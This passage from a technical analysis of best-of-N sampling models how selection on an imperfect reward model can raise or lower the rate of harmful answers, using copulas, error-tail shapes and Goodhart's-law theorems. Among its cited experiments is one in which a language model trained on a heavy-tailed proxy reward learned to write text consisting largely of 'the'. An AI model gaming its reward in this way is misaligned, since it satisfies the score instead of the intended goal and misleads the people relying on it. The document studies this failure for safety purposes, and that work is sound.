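where T_(ν+1) is the cumulative distribution function of Student's t with ν + 1 degrees of freedom, and x_u and x_p are the t values (with ν degrees of freedom) at ranks u and 1 − p.

Now give both reward models a correlation of ρ = −0.5, so that higher scores generally go to milder answers. In each, score and severity put two randomly chosen answers in opposite orders two-thirds of the time. With p = 1% and ν = 4, the selected harm rates are:

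| N | Gaussian copula | Student-t copula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.32% | 0.36% |
| 4 | 0.11% | 0.35% |
| 16 | 0.019% | 0.62% |
| 64 | 0.004% | 1.2% |
| 256 | 0.001% | 2.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.0004% | 3.2% |
| Limit | 0 | 13% |

At N = 2, the Gaussian and Student-t harm rates are almost the same. The Student-t rate reaches its minimum at N = 3, returns to the base rate between N = 16 and N = 64, and keeps rising. By N = 1,024, it is thousands of times the Gaussian rate.

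The two formulas differ in their denominators. In the Gaussian case the spread of severity at a given score is fixed, so once the average severity has moved far below the threshold, almost nothing exceeds it. In the Student-t case the spread grows in proportion to the score. At very high scores the threshold x_p becomes negligible next to both terms, and the harm curve approaches

T_(ν+1)(ρ√((ν + 1)/(1 − ρ²)))

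This limit doesn't depend on the base harm rate p. Whether p is 1% or one in a million, enough draws bring the selected harm rate to 13%, although the rarer harm needs far more of them. *Prediction based on conditional distributions of vine copulas* (2018) explains why: given an extreme value of one quantity, the rank of the other concentrates at 0 and 1. With ρ = −0.5 and ν = 4, about 87% of the very highest-scoring answers are among the mildest the model produces and the other 13% are among the most severe, so moving the harm threshold between those two groups doesn't change the limit.

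When the correlation is zero, the harm curve under the Student-t copula is symmetric about the middle of the ranking, with harm concentrated at both ends. Best-of-two leaves the harm rate at exactly 1%, and a test of whether score predicts harm on average would show no relationship. But the harm rate reaches nearly 20% at N = 1,000 and approaches 50% as N grows. Under the Gaussian copula, zero correlation means independence, so the rate stays at 1% for every N.

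A Gaussian copula has one parameter, the correlation, which determines whether the harm rate rises or falls at N = 2 and at every larger N. Assuming this copula therefore means assuming that the correlation matters rather than the extreme tail. Under a Student-t copula, the extreme tail can move the harm rate in the opposite direction to the one the correlation implies.

### The same split in scores of right and wrong answers

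Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) reach the same conclusion without copulas in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, though they study correctness rather than harm. They model the scores of correct and incorrect answers as two separate distributions. Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. They find that whether a second draw helps depends on how often a correct answer outscores an incorrect one in a pairwise comparison, while at large N the outcome depends on which distribution's upper tail extends further.

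For two normal distributions, the average scores decide the first step and the spreads decide the limit. If correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect ones the larger standard deviation, accuracy rises and later falls. Yano and colleagues estimate the N at which the two highest scores draw level as

exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. They describe this as a rough scale for the crossover, not as the exact best N.

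Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher on average than wrong ones and have a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers have a standard deviation of 1.2, the reward model scores a correct answer above a wrong one 74% of the time, and the crossover comes at around N = 270,000. If their standard deviation is 1.5, this pairwise accuracy only falls to 71%, but the crossover drops to around N = 7. Few developers would worry about a difference of three percentage points, yet the first reward model is safe at any practical N and the second fails at small N.

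### Correlation among the top answers is no substitute

A natural response is to recompute the correlation using only the highest-scoring answers. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) analyze this correlation for a general goal and a measure equal to the goal plus an error. They find that a high overall correlation, ρ, offers little protection when extreme errors are common enough. Their rule of thumb for such errors is that selecting less than the top √(ρ^−2 − 1) of options can be counterproductive. By this rule, a correlation of 0.99 is enough to select the top 14%, but selecting the top 1% requires 0.99995. Best-of-N typically returns an answer from about the top 1/N, so these fractions correspond to N of about 7 and 100.

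The top-only correlation also collapses in harmless cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that it falls to zero, though very slowly, when goal and error are both normal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allow the goal and the error to depend on each other and find the same decline. They also prove that the expected goal grows without limit as the measure rises, provided the goal varies more than the error does. They call this combination of a vanishing correlation and a growing goal benign. A correlation near zero at the top can therefore accompany steady improvement, because selecting a narrow range of scores leaves little variation to correlate. A developer worried about harm needs to know the level of h(u) among top answers, and the correlation between h(u) and score within that group is a poor guide to that level.

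### Five families compared

Comparing several other copula families shows how much outcomes can vary at the same level of average agreement. Because some standard families describe only positive dependence, the next table uses an undesirable reward model that tends to give more severe answers higher scores. In every row, score and severity put two random answers in the same order three-quarters of the time, and p is 1%. The third column gives the upper tail dependence coefficient λ, the usual measure of whether two quantities are extreme together.

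| Family | Parameter | λ | P_100 | Limit of P_N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clayton | θ = 2 | 0 | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| Frank | θ = 5.7 | 0 | 5.3% | 5.6% |
| Gaussian | ρ = 0.71 | 0 | 24% | 100% |
| Student-t, ν = 4 | ρ = 0.71 | 0.40 | 35% | 96% |
| Gumbel | θ = 2 | 0.59 | 46% | 100% |

At N = 2 all five rates lie between 1.5% and 2%. At N = 100 the highest is sixteen times the lowest.

Clayton and Gumbel are both Archimedean copulas, which means that a single decreasing function φ, the generator, builds them through the equation φ(C(u, v)) = φ(u) + φ(v). That makes their limits easy to derive. According to *Conditional Tail Independence in Archimedean Copula Models* (2019), the probability that V is at most v, given U = u, is φ′(u)/φ′(C(u, v)), where φ′ is the slope of φ. At the top of the ranking u = 1 and C(1, 1 − p) = 1 − p, so

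h(1) = 1 − φ′(1)/φ′(1 − p)

Only the slope of the generator at two points matters. *Copula Analysis of Risk* (2025), which uses copulas to model financial losses, lists both generators. Clayton's is φ(t) = (t^−θ − 1)/θ, with slope −t^−(1+θ). Substituting gives

h(1) = 1 − (1 − p)^(1+θ)

For rare harms this is about (1 + θ)p, so with θ = 2, unlimited selection can at most roughly triple the harm rate. Under the Clayton copula, the ranks of score and severity are strongly dependent at the bottom, where low-scoring answers are reliably mild, and only weakly dependent at the top. Most of the agreement between score and severity comes from low-scoring answers, which best-of-N almost never returns.

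Gumbel's generator is φ(t) = (−ln t)^θ. For any θ above 1, its slope at t = 1 is zero, so the fraction is zero and h(1) = 1. Dependence in the Gumbel copula is strongest at the top, and the harm rate approaches 1 much faster than in the Gaussian case. In the table's example, the Gumbel harm rate passes 50% soon after N = 1/p = 100, while the Gaussian rate takes more than a thousand draws to do so.

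Researchers have fitted named copulas to language models for other purposes. *CopRoute* (2026) includes Gaussian and Student-t copulas among several dependence models for routing questions between language models. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025) uses a copula to link a model's refusals with the errors it makes when it has to answer. It compares the Gaussian, Student-t, Clayton and Gumbel families and chooses the Gaussian, partly because it fits better on average and partly because it is simple. That choice seems reasonable for studying refusals, but it would be risky for best-of-N because an average fit, like a pair count, barely reflects the top thousandth of answers.

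No published work appears to apply these families to harm under best-of-N. The harm rates in the two tables follow from the best-of-N integral and standard properties of copulas, so they show what is possible. Nobody has measured which family, if any, describes a real reward model.

### Why a tail coefficient of zero is not reassuring

Since the tail matters, the usual coefficient of tail dependence looks like the right number to report. *Statistical Modeling of Spatial Extremes* (2012) defines it as a limit that, with q for the size of the top fraction, is

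λ = limit as q → 0 of P(V > 1 − q given U > 1 − q)

We can measure what share of the top 1% of answers by score is also in the top 1% by severity, then repeat this for the top 0.1% and smaller fractions. The upper tail dependence coefficient is the limit of that share as the fraction approaches zero.

The upper tail dependence coefficient λ does not predict the limit of P_N in the table. *Localized Anomaly Detection via Differentiable D-vine Copulas* (2026) lists the Gaussian, Clayton and Frank copulas as having zero upper tail dependence, yet their harm rates in the table tend to 100%, 3% and 5.6%. For the Gaussian copula, λ is zero at every correlation below 1. The mismatch also occurs when λ is positive. In the earlier Student-t example with ρ = −0.5, λ is about 1.2%, but the harm rate tends to 13%.

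The discrepancy arises because the severity threshold rises as q shrinks in the definition of λ but stays fixed in best-of-N with a fixed p. Take the Gaussian copula with ρ = 0.3. Among answers in the top q by score, the typical severity is about 0.3 × √(2 ln(1/q)), which grows without limit as q shrinks and eventually passes any fixed threshold, so harm becomes certain in the limit. But the threshold for being in the top q by severity is about √(2 ln(1/q)), more than three times as high, and the gap keeps widening, so λ = 0.

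*Multivariate Tail Estimation* (2015) treats the tail dependence coefficient as one value of a limiting distribution, in which the threshold for the second quantity is some multiple of the threshold for the first. The full distribution is more informative than the coefficient alone, but both thresholds still move further into the tail together. No summary of this kind can distinguish Gaussian from Clayton dependence, because all its values are zero for both.

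Khorrami Chokami and Kratz show that λ = 0 exactly when, as N grows, the severity attached to the highest score (its concomitant) almost never reaches the level of the greatest severity among all N answers. This offers little reassurance about a harm that occurs in 1% of answers, because 1,000 draws typically contain about ten harmful answers, and the returned answer can be one of them without being the worst. The result becomes relevant when harmful answers are so rare that N draws contain only about one.

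### When harm is as rare as one in N

To study that case, we set the base harm rate to p = c/N, with c fixed, so that it shrinks as N grows. The N draws then contain c harmful answers on average, however large N is. With c = 1, for example, a developer might draw a thousand answers when one in a thousand is harmful, or a million when one in a million is.

The winner's rank is close to 1, so it helps to magnify the gap by a factor of N and write the rank as 1 − x/N. The gap x exceeds any given value with probability (1 − x/N)^N, which tends to e^−x. The corresponding magnified version of the copula is the tail dependence function:

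Λ(x, c) = limit as N → ∞ of N × P(U > 1 − x/N and V > 1 − c/N)

The coefficient λ is its value at x = c = 1. For large N, the probability of being in the top x/N by score and also harmful is about Λ(x, c)/N. Differentiating with respect to the rank gap x/N gives the harm rate at that rank, which is ∂Λ(x, c)/∂x. Averaging over the winner's gap gives

P_N → ∫₀^∞ e^−x ∂Λ(x, c)/∂x dx

Integration by parts turns this into ∫₀^∞ e^−x Λ(x, c) dx, which requires no derivative. Since Λ(x, c) can't exceed either x or c, the integral is at most 1 − e^−c. The earlier ceiling, 1 − (1 − p)^N, becomes this same bound when p = c/N.

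For the Gumbel copula, Λ(x, c) = x + c − (x^θ + c^θ)^(1/θ). With θ = 2 and c = 1, the limit is 46%, compared with a ceiling of 63%. This explains the Gumbel entry at N = 100 and p = 1% in the table of families. A one-in-a-million harm with a million draws would also give very nearly 46%. When Λ is positive, making the harm rarer offers no protection if N rises by the same factor.

For the Gaussian copula, Λ is zero, so P_N tends to 0 when p = c/N. Because p also tends to 0, this limit is less useful than knowing whether P_N shrinks faster or more slowly than p.

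Set c = 1. The harm threshold is then roughly √(2 ln N), the same as the winner's typical score. The winner's severity is about ρ√(2 ln N) + √(1 − ρ²) × Z, so the answer is harmful only if the noise covers the difference:

Z > (1 − ρ)√(2 ln N) / √(1 − ρ²) = √((1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)) × √(2 ln N)

A normal variable exceeds a large value t with probability of about e^(−t²/2), ignoring slower-moving factors. Substituting the right-hand side for t gives

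P_N ≈ N^(−(1−ρ)/(1+ρ))

and dividing by p = 1/N gives the amplification, the factor by which selection multiplies the harm rate:

P_N / p ≈ N^(2ρ/(1+ρ))

Both hold up to logarithmic factors. This derivation goes slightly beyond Hashorva's result, which concerns ordinary values of Z, because here Z has to be increasingly large. A model of joint tails by Ledford and Tawn, which Khorrami Chokami and Kratz set out and extend, covers this case. In that model, the probability that both quantities are in their top 1/N behaves like N^(−1/η), apart from a slowly varying factor, where η is a second coefficient that still distinguishes between copulas when λ is zero. For the Gaussian copula, η = (1 + ρ)/2. The winner comes from roughly the top 1/N, so we multiply the joint probability by N, which gives the same power of N as before.

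The coefficient η is 1/2 when the two quantities are independent, and the amplification then does not scale as a power of N. Clayton dependence also has η = 1/2, which is consistent with its fixed multiplier of 1 + θ. The amplification grows with N when η is above 1/2, and selection makes a rare harm even rarer when η is below 1/2.

The logarithmic factors are large enough to matter at realistic N. With ρ = 0.3 and N = 1,000, the formula gives a 24-fold amplification, but a direct calculation gives about 14-fold. That raises the probability of a one-in-a-thousand harm to 1.4%. With a million draws and a one-in-a-million harm, the amplification is about 290-fold, so the user would receive a harmful answer roughly once in 3,500 prompts.

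The Student-t copula with ρ = −0.5 and ν = 4 does worse than the Gaussian copula, even though its reward model tends to give harmful answers lower scores and the Gaussian one tends to give them higher scores. The Student-t copula's Λ is small but positive, and the integral is about 1%. With a million draws per prompt and a one-in-a-million chance that each draw is harmful, the user would receive a harmful answer about once in 100 prompts.

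## Which reward-model errors put harmful answers at the top?

A copula describes how score and harm depend on each other, but not which mistakes by the reward model produce that dependence. To study the mistakes themselves, we can split each score into two parts:

score = true quality + error

The simplest assumption is that the reward model's errors are independent of quality, so they have the same distribution for good and bad answers. The upper tail of that distribution then determines what happens as N grows. But whatever the tail, independent errors can't make best-of-N more harmful than a single draw. Best-of-N can be more harmful only if the errors are distributed differently for harmful and harmless answers.

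### Three kinds of error tail

Give every harmless answer a quality of 1 and every harmful answer a quality of 0, and let f be the probability density of the error. An answer with score s is then either harmless with an error of s − 1 or harmful with an error of s. By Bayes' rule,

odds of harm at score s = p/(1 − p) × f(s)/f(s − 1)

A harmful answer needs an error one point larger than a harmless answer does to reach the same score, so how often harmful answers get the top score depends on how much rarer that larger error is.

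If the errors are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the ratio f(s)/f(s − 1) is e^(−(2s − 1)/(2σ²)). It shrinks toward zero as s rises, and the harm rate among top answers shrinks with it.

Laplace errors have a density proportional to e^(−|x|/b), where b is the scale. For every score above 1, the ratio is e^(−1/b). Selection lowers the odds of harm by that factor and then has no further effect, so the harm rate levels off at

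p / (p + (1 − p)e^(1/b))

With p = 1% and b = 0.5, this is about 0.14%.

Under a heavy-tailed distribution such as Student's t, the ratio approaches 1. An error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99, so a score of 100 is almost no evidence of whether the answer is harmful, and the harm rate returns to p.

The next table gives the harm rate at different scores when p = 1%. All three error distributions have a standard deviation of 0.71, and the Student-t errors have three degrees of freedom.

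| Score | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors | Student-t errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37% | 0.14% | 0.11% |
| 2 | 0.05% | 0.14% | 0.11% |
| 3 | 0.007% | 0.14% | 0.23% |
| 5 | 0.0001% | 0.14% | 0.42% |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.14% | 0.66% |
| 100 | practically 0 | 0.14% | 0.96% |

At a score of 1, which is typical for a harmless answer, the heavy-tailed reward model looks the best of the three.

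Gui and colleagues prove the general result for any bounded true quality. Let λ be the rate at which the logarithm of f falls when the error is very large. The quality of top-ranked answers follows the original quality distribution, reweighted in proportion to e^(λ × quality). For Gaussian errors, λ is infinite, so only answers of the highest quality remain. For Laplace errors, λ is 1/b, which gives the plateau. For heavy-tailed errors, λ is zero, so the weights are all equal and the expected quality is the same as without selection. Gaussian and Laplace errors are both light-tailed, so light tails alone don't guarantee that harm disappears.

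The error distribution also determines whether expected quality can decline on the way to the limit. If the logarithm of f is concave, as it is for Gaussian and Laplace errors, expected quality never falls as the score rises, and extra draws never make the result worse. For any other error distribution, there are two quality levels for which expected quality falls over some range of scores.

P_N can be slow to return to the average as N grows. With the Student-t errors in the table, about one answer in 10,000 scores above 10, and P_N is still only about 0.7% at N = 10,000. The return takes longer when the power-law tail is lighter. Gui and colleagues ran simulations with quality spread evenly over a fixed range. They found that quality had always begun to decline by N = 512 when the Student-t errors had six or fewer degrees of freedom, but was still rising at that point with 30 degrees of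 freedom, although in theory it must eventually return to the average in both cases.

A higher correlation between score and quality delays the decline but does not prevent it. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, the best N in these simulations was 12 when the correlation was 0.5 and 32 when it was 0.95. By N = 512, quality had fallen from its peak by 0.50 in the first case and 0.30 in the second, on a scale from −1.73 to 1.73.

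Heavy-tailed errors can undo the benefit of best-of-N sampling even when they are rare. Suppose a reward model's errors are Gaussian except for one answer in a million, which receives a heavy-tailed error. Gui and colleagues prove that quality still returns to the average as N grows, because almost all the extreme scores come from those rare answers. At N = 100, however, the rare errors can change P_N by at most 0.01 percentage points, so no practical test at that N would detect them.

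### Independent errors cannot raise harm above the base rate

A return to the base rate p wastes the extra draws, but it leaves the user no worse off than with a single answer. Independent errors never make the harm rate higher than this at any N. Under independence, harmful answers have the same score distribution as harmless ones, shifted down by one point. A harmful draw is therefore at most as likely as a harmless one to beat the other N − 1 draws, so the probability that the winner is harmful, P_N, is at most p.

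This argument does not depend on the tail of the error distribution. It also holds when quality is graded, as long as the harmful answers are those below some quality threshold. If best-of-N returns harmful answers more often than a single draw does, the reward model's errors must depend on harm.

A reward model's errors can depend on whether an answer is harmful. Suppose people prefer detailed answers, and the dangerous answers to some prompt tend to be detailed. A reward model that predicted people's preferences perfectly would still score those answers too highly as a measure of harmlessness. The average error would be higher for harmful answers, which would show up in an average ranking. Errors can also have the same average for harmful and harmless answers and differ only in their spread or tail, which is harder to notice.

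### When bad answers have the noisiest scores

Gui and colleagues analyze Gaussian errors whose standard deviation σ depends on quality. For answers of quality r, the logarithm of the density at score s is, apart from a constant,

−(s − r)²/(2σ²) − ln σ

Expanding the square gives −s²/(2σ²) + sr/σ² − r²/(2σ²). At high enough scores, the spread always matters more than quality, because it affects the first term, which grows in proportion to s², while quality affects the second, which grows only in proportion to s. Expected quality at the top of the ranking therefore approaches whichever quality level has the largest errors. If that is the worst level, best-of-N ends up returning the worst answers.

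In a simulation, the reward model's errors were about seven times as large for the worst answers as for the best. Average quality was 0 and the highest possible quality was 1.73. With correlations of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 between score and quality, the best N was 4, 6, 12 and 32, respectively. In the worst case, quality fell by 1.94 between its peak and N = 512. Because the peak could not have been above 1.73, quality ended below average, and selection was worse than picking at random. At a correlation of 0.8, quality still fell by 0.6, even though the reward model ordered 83% of pairs correctly. At 0.9 and 0.95, quality had not declined by N = 512, although theory predicts that it would at larger N.

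Unequal noise isn't always harmful. When Gui and colleagues gave the best answers the largest errors instead, quality was highest at N = 512 for every correlation. But if mediocre answers have the noisiest scores, stronger selection can bring quality back toward the average. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution, answers within one standard deviation of the average receive normal errors with variance 4, and all other answers are scored perfectly. Although the errors average zero at every quality level and have light tails, nearly all extreme scores go to answers near the average, so expected quality returns to the average as the score rises. If the errors were normal and independent of quality, expected quality would grow without limit.

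### How long the wider group takes to win

When harm is yes-or-no, there are only two quality levels, so unequal noise means that the scores of harmful and harmless answers have different spreads. Suppose both groups' scores are normally distributed, with a higher mean for harmless answers and a larger standard deviation for harmful ones. Yano and colleagues study this case for correct and incorrect answers. In their data from mathematics and programming problems, the scores of incorrect answers were often more widely spread.

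Their formula for the crossover, quoted earlier, follows from the size of the highest score. The highest of N normal draws is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln N) standard deviations. The two groups' highest scores are therefore level when

harmless mean + harmless spread × √(2 ln N) = harmful mean + harmful spread × √(2 ln N)

Rearranging gives √(2 ln N) = (mean gap)/(spread gap), so

N = exp((mean gap)² / (2(spread gap)²))

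With a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.3, the crossover is at N ≈ 259.

This calculation gives each group N draws. If harmful answers are rare, only about pN of the draws are harmful, and the highest of a few scores is lower than the highest of many. The equation becomes

harmless mean + harmless spread × √(2 ln((1 − p)N)) = harmful mean + harmful spread × √(2 ln(pN))

Yano and colleagues also give this version, but they leave the correction out of their method for choosing N because it barely changed accuracy in their experiments. The correction has a large effect when harms are rare. With spreads of 1 and 1.3, a mean gap of 1 and p = 1%, it moves the crossover from 259 to about two billion. Even that is too low, because √(2 ln N) overstates the highest score. The exact crossover, where half of the returned answers are harmful, is about 20 billion.

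This reward model is not necessarily safe at every practical N. A developer would want to stop long before the crossover, where a harmful answer becomes as likely as a harmless one. In the same example, P_N falls from 1% to about 0.4% near N = 10, is back at 1% near N = 3,000, and keeps rising.

Making the harm rarer hardly delays this return to the base rate. The harm rate at a given score exceeds p wherever the harmful density is higher than the harmless one. In this example, with a harmful mean of 0, that happens above a score of 4.65, which about one answer in 7,500 exceeds. Neither density depends on p, so a one-in-a-million harm would also return to its base rate at around N = 3,000 and exceed it at larger N.

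### Equal spread, heavier tail

Harmful answers can also get the highest scores when their errors have the same mean and variance as those of other answers. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove this with an example in which the goal has no lower limit. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is slightly heavier when the goal is worse. As selection on the measure becomes stronger, the expected goal falls to minus infinity. This happens because extreme scores go to the answers with the heaviest error tails, and for every answer in this example there is a worse one with a heavier tail.

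The same effect occurs with yes-or-no harm. Let harmless scores be normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. Let harmful scores have mean 0 and the same standard deviation, but follow a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The reward model then scores the harmless answer higher in about 94% of pairs. With p = 1%, the selected harm rates are approximately:

| N | P_N |
|---|---|
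| 1 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.13% |
| 100 | 0.23% |
| 1,000 | 1.4% |
| 10,000 | 10% |
| 100,000 | 55% |

If the harmless scores had the same Student-t tail as the harmful ones, the errors would be independent of harm and P_N could never exceed 1%.

Gui and colleagues rank these effects by importance. At extreme scores, the group with the heaviest tail predominates. If the tails have the same shape, the group with the larger spread predominates. Average scores matter only if both the shape and the spread are equal. A pair count mostly reflects average scores, the least important of the three factors here.

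### What the theorems on Goodhart's law assume

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimize it. Three papers turn it into theorems about a score that equals a goal plus an error, and they differ mainly in how they allow the error to depend on the goal.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang assume independence everywhere except in the worst-case example above. With a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and exponential errors, they prove that the expected goal reaches a plateau, as in the Laplace case. If the errors average 0.1, the plateau is at 0.90. With power-law errors, the expected goal rises, then falls back to its average without selection. They also prove that goal and score become negatively correlated among the top answers. They explain that the larger a power-law error must be to clear a threshold, the further it tends to overshoot. For example, if the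 error density falls as x^−3.5, then among answers that score above 10, those with a goal of 0 score 16.7 on average and those with a goal of 1 score 16.0, so even within this group a higher score suggests a lower goal.

Suppose the goal is unbounded and, like the error, follows a power law. If the goal has the heavier tail, the highest scores belong to the best options. This doesn't help when a reward model's errors have a heavier tail for harmful answers, because harmlessness has a maximum.

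For log-normal errors, El-Mhamdi and Hoang could only compute the result numerically. They found that the goal's expected value rose, fell and then rose again, but warned that the computation might be unreliable. Because log-normal errors are heavy-tailed, the theorem of Gui and colleagues implies that any second rise is temporary and that the expected value converges to its average without selection.

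Kwa and colleagues prove one set of results about selection by score and another about reinforcement learning, where developers usually penalize the trained model for moving away from the original. The penalty is based on the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Without assuming independence, they show that if the proxy score is heavy-tailed, a trained model can have an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original. Such a model only has to make a few answers with enormous scores slightly more common. If the true quality is light-tailed, a model this close to the original can't be much better than it.

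In one experiment, a small language model was trained with an artificially heavy-tailed reward based on how often the word "the" appeared in its text. The reward passed one billion, and the model wrote text consisting largely of "the".

Best-of-N can't exploit this loophole, because N fixes how far it moves from the original model. For continuous scores, its KL divergence from that model is ln N − (N − 1)/N, or 3.2 at N = 64, whatever the shape of the tail. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit on the proxy score. If the probability of a score above t falls at least as fast as e^(−t^θ), the expected highest score grows no faster than (ln N)^(1/θ), even when θ is below 1, which allows heavy tails. This bound doesn't limit harm, because the harm rate still returns to p when errors are independent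 and have a tail of exactly this form with θ below 1.

In their results relevant to best-of-N, Kwa and colleagues model optimization as keeping only answers that score above a threshold, and they assume that error and quality are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected quality of the kept answers returns to the unselected average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and quality has no upper limit, expected quality grows without limit. Exponential errors meet neither condition, which is consistent with the plateau.

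They checked these predictions by simulating best-of-N up to N = 65,536. Quality varied twice as much as the error for every error distribution except the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite. With normal errors, quality kept rising as N increased. With Student-t and log-normal errors, it rose and then fell, and in five of six cases the fall began around N = 100 or 1,000. With Lévy errors, selection never noticeably improved quality.

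Majka and El-Mhamdi drop independence in two specific models. In the first, goal and error are jointly normal. When the goal varies more than the error does, the expected goal grows without limit, as described earlier. Their formula also shows why that condition matters. Above a high threshold, the expected goal is approximately the threshold multiplied by

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the multiplier is −0.25, so raising the threshold makes the goal worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi conclude that for light tails, dependence doesn't change the kind of outcome. That is true within their model when a exceeds b, but joint normality also forces the error to have the same spread at every level of the goal. It therefore excludes the unequal noise that sends best-of-N to the worst answers.

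In their second model, the goal has an exponential distribution with mean 1, and answers with a low goal tend to receive large errors. The errors follow a power law with density proportional to x^−b, starting from a smallest value η. Among answers that score above a high threshold m, the expected goal is approximately

(η/m)^(b − 1)

The expected goal falls to zero, its lowest possible value, and it falls faster when b is larger and the tail is therefore lighter. With η = 1 and m = 10, the expected goal is 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.001 for b = 4. This seems to contradict the earlier points about heavy tails.

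The contradiction disappears when we rank answers instead of comparing their scores. A lighter tail makes the expected goal fall faster as the score rises, but it also makes a score of 10 rarer, because the fraction of answers that score above m is also approximately (η/m)^(b − 1). The top 1% of answers therefore has an expected goal of about 0.01 for every b. Under best-of-N, the expected goal of the returned answer is about 2/N for large N, whatever the value of b.

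The three papers use overlapping names for their outcomes, and two of the names have two meanings:

| Name | Used by | What strong selection does to the goal | Equivalent for harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Majka and El-Mhamdi | Brings it to its maximum, although its correlation with the score vanishes at the top | P_N approaches 0 |
| Weak | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Stops affecting it | P_N levels off |
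| Weak | Majka and El-Mhamdi | Leaves it short of its maximum | P_N stays above 0 |
| Catastrophic | Kwa and colleagues | Returns it to the unselected average while the score keeps rising | P_N approaches p |
| Strong | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Makes it fall as the score rises among top answers | h(u) rises near the top |
| Strong | Majka and El-Mhamdi | Brings it to its minimum | P_N approaches 100% |
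| Infinite | El-Mhamdi and Hoang | Makes it fall without limit | None, since a rate can't exceed 100% |

Independent heavy-tailed errors with a bounded goal therefore count as catastrophic under Kwa and colleagues' definition, strong under El-Mhamdi and Hoang's, and weak under Majka and El-Mhamdi's. For safety, the name "catastrophic" is misleading, because the harm rate is p, the same as without selection. The outcome to fear is the one Majka and El-Mhamdi call strong.

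### Early measurements of reward-model tails

In 2024, Kwa and colleagues examined the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on the language model Pythia 1.4B. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 short texts generated by the open chat model Llama 2 7B-chat. The Pythia-based model's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on the generated texts were both approximately normal.

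It was unclear whether Starling's scores on random tokens were heavy-tailed. The Hill estimator, which uses the largest values in a sample to measure how heavy the tail is, gave about 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere. A stable value of 0.20 would match a Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the generated texts, because deployed models don't write random tokens, and concluded that the reward models were probably light-tailed.

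Because random sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also searched directly for token sequences with high scores. The highest-scoring sequences they found were only about 2 points above average, and Llama was astronomically unlikely to generate them. They acknowledged that a stronger search might find more.

Samples of this size are too small to determine the shape of a tail. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) puts the standard error of one common estimate for a light tail at about 1 divided by the square root of the number of extreme values used. The top 1% of 16,000 texts is 160 values, which gives a standard error of about 0.08. The shape parameter is 0 for a light tail and 0.1 for a Student-t tail with ten degrees of freedom, so an error that large would make the two hard to distinguish.

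Papers also differ in what they mean by "heavy-tailed". *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) rescales scores to lie between 0 and 1 and calls a prompt heavy-tailed when many of its answers score close to 1. Kwa and colleagues use the term to mean that a few answers score far above all the others. A prompt could easily be heavy-tailed in one sense but not the other.

The larger problem is that the measurements are of scores, while the theorems are about errors. Kwa and colleagues argue that if the sum of quality and error is light-tailed, the error almost certainly is too. But light-tailed errors prevent harm from rising only if they are independent of harm, which Kwa and colleagues consider unlikely in practice. P_N also depends only on ranks, so the shape of the score distribution has no effect on it. Gui and colleagues later used the same Starling model to select among answers to Python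 programming problems. Its scores had looked normally distributed, but the share of correct programs fell by 16.5 percentage points between N = 1 and N = 32.

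## How well do the formulas predict measured best-of-N curves?

Dorner and colleagues, Gui and colleagues, and Yano and colleagues all compared their formulas with best-of-N results from real language models and reward models. They measured correctness, meaning whether a final answer matched the known solution, a program passed its tests, or a response followed checkable instructions. None of them measured harm, so this section uses incorrect answers in place of harmful ones. Here p is the share of answers that are incorrect, and P_N is the chance that best-of-N returns an incorrect answer.

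A close match between formula and measurement means little if both come from the same answers. The best-of-N integral is an identity, so applying it to the harm curve measured on a set of answers will give the same result as simulating best-of-N on that set. To test a formula's predictions, researchers have to apply it to something new, such as fresh answers, other prompts or a larger N.

### Reading best-of-N accuracy from an ROC curve

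Dorner and colleagues use the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, a standard tool for evaluating classifiers. Suppose a developer accepts every answer that scores above some threshold. Let T be the fraction of correct answers that pass and F the fraction of incorrect answers that pass. The ROC curve plots T against F as the threshold drops from the highest score to the lowest and both fractions rise from 0 to 1. For a perfect reward model, the curve runs straight up the left edge and then along the top. If scores are unrelated to correctness, the curve is the diagonal. The area under the curve is the pair count from the earlier sections, the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher.

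Once p is known, the ROC curve contains the same information as the harm curve. Over a narrow band of scores, the slope of the ROC curve is the fraction of all correct answers that fall in the band divided by the fraction of all incorrect answers that do. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an answer in the band is incorrect is

h = p / (p + (1 − p) × slope)

Dorner and colleagues prove an exact formula for best-of-N accuracy. Written for P_N, which is 1 minus accuracy, it is

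P_N = p × N × ∫₀¹ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF, where ψ(F) = p(1 − F) + (1 − p)(1 − T(F))

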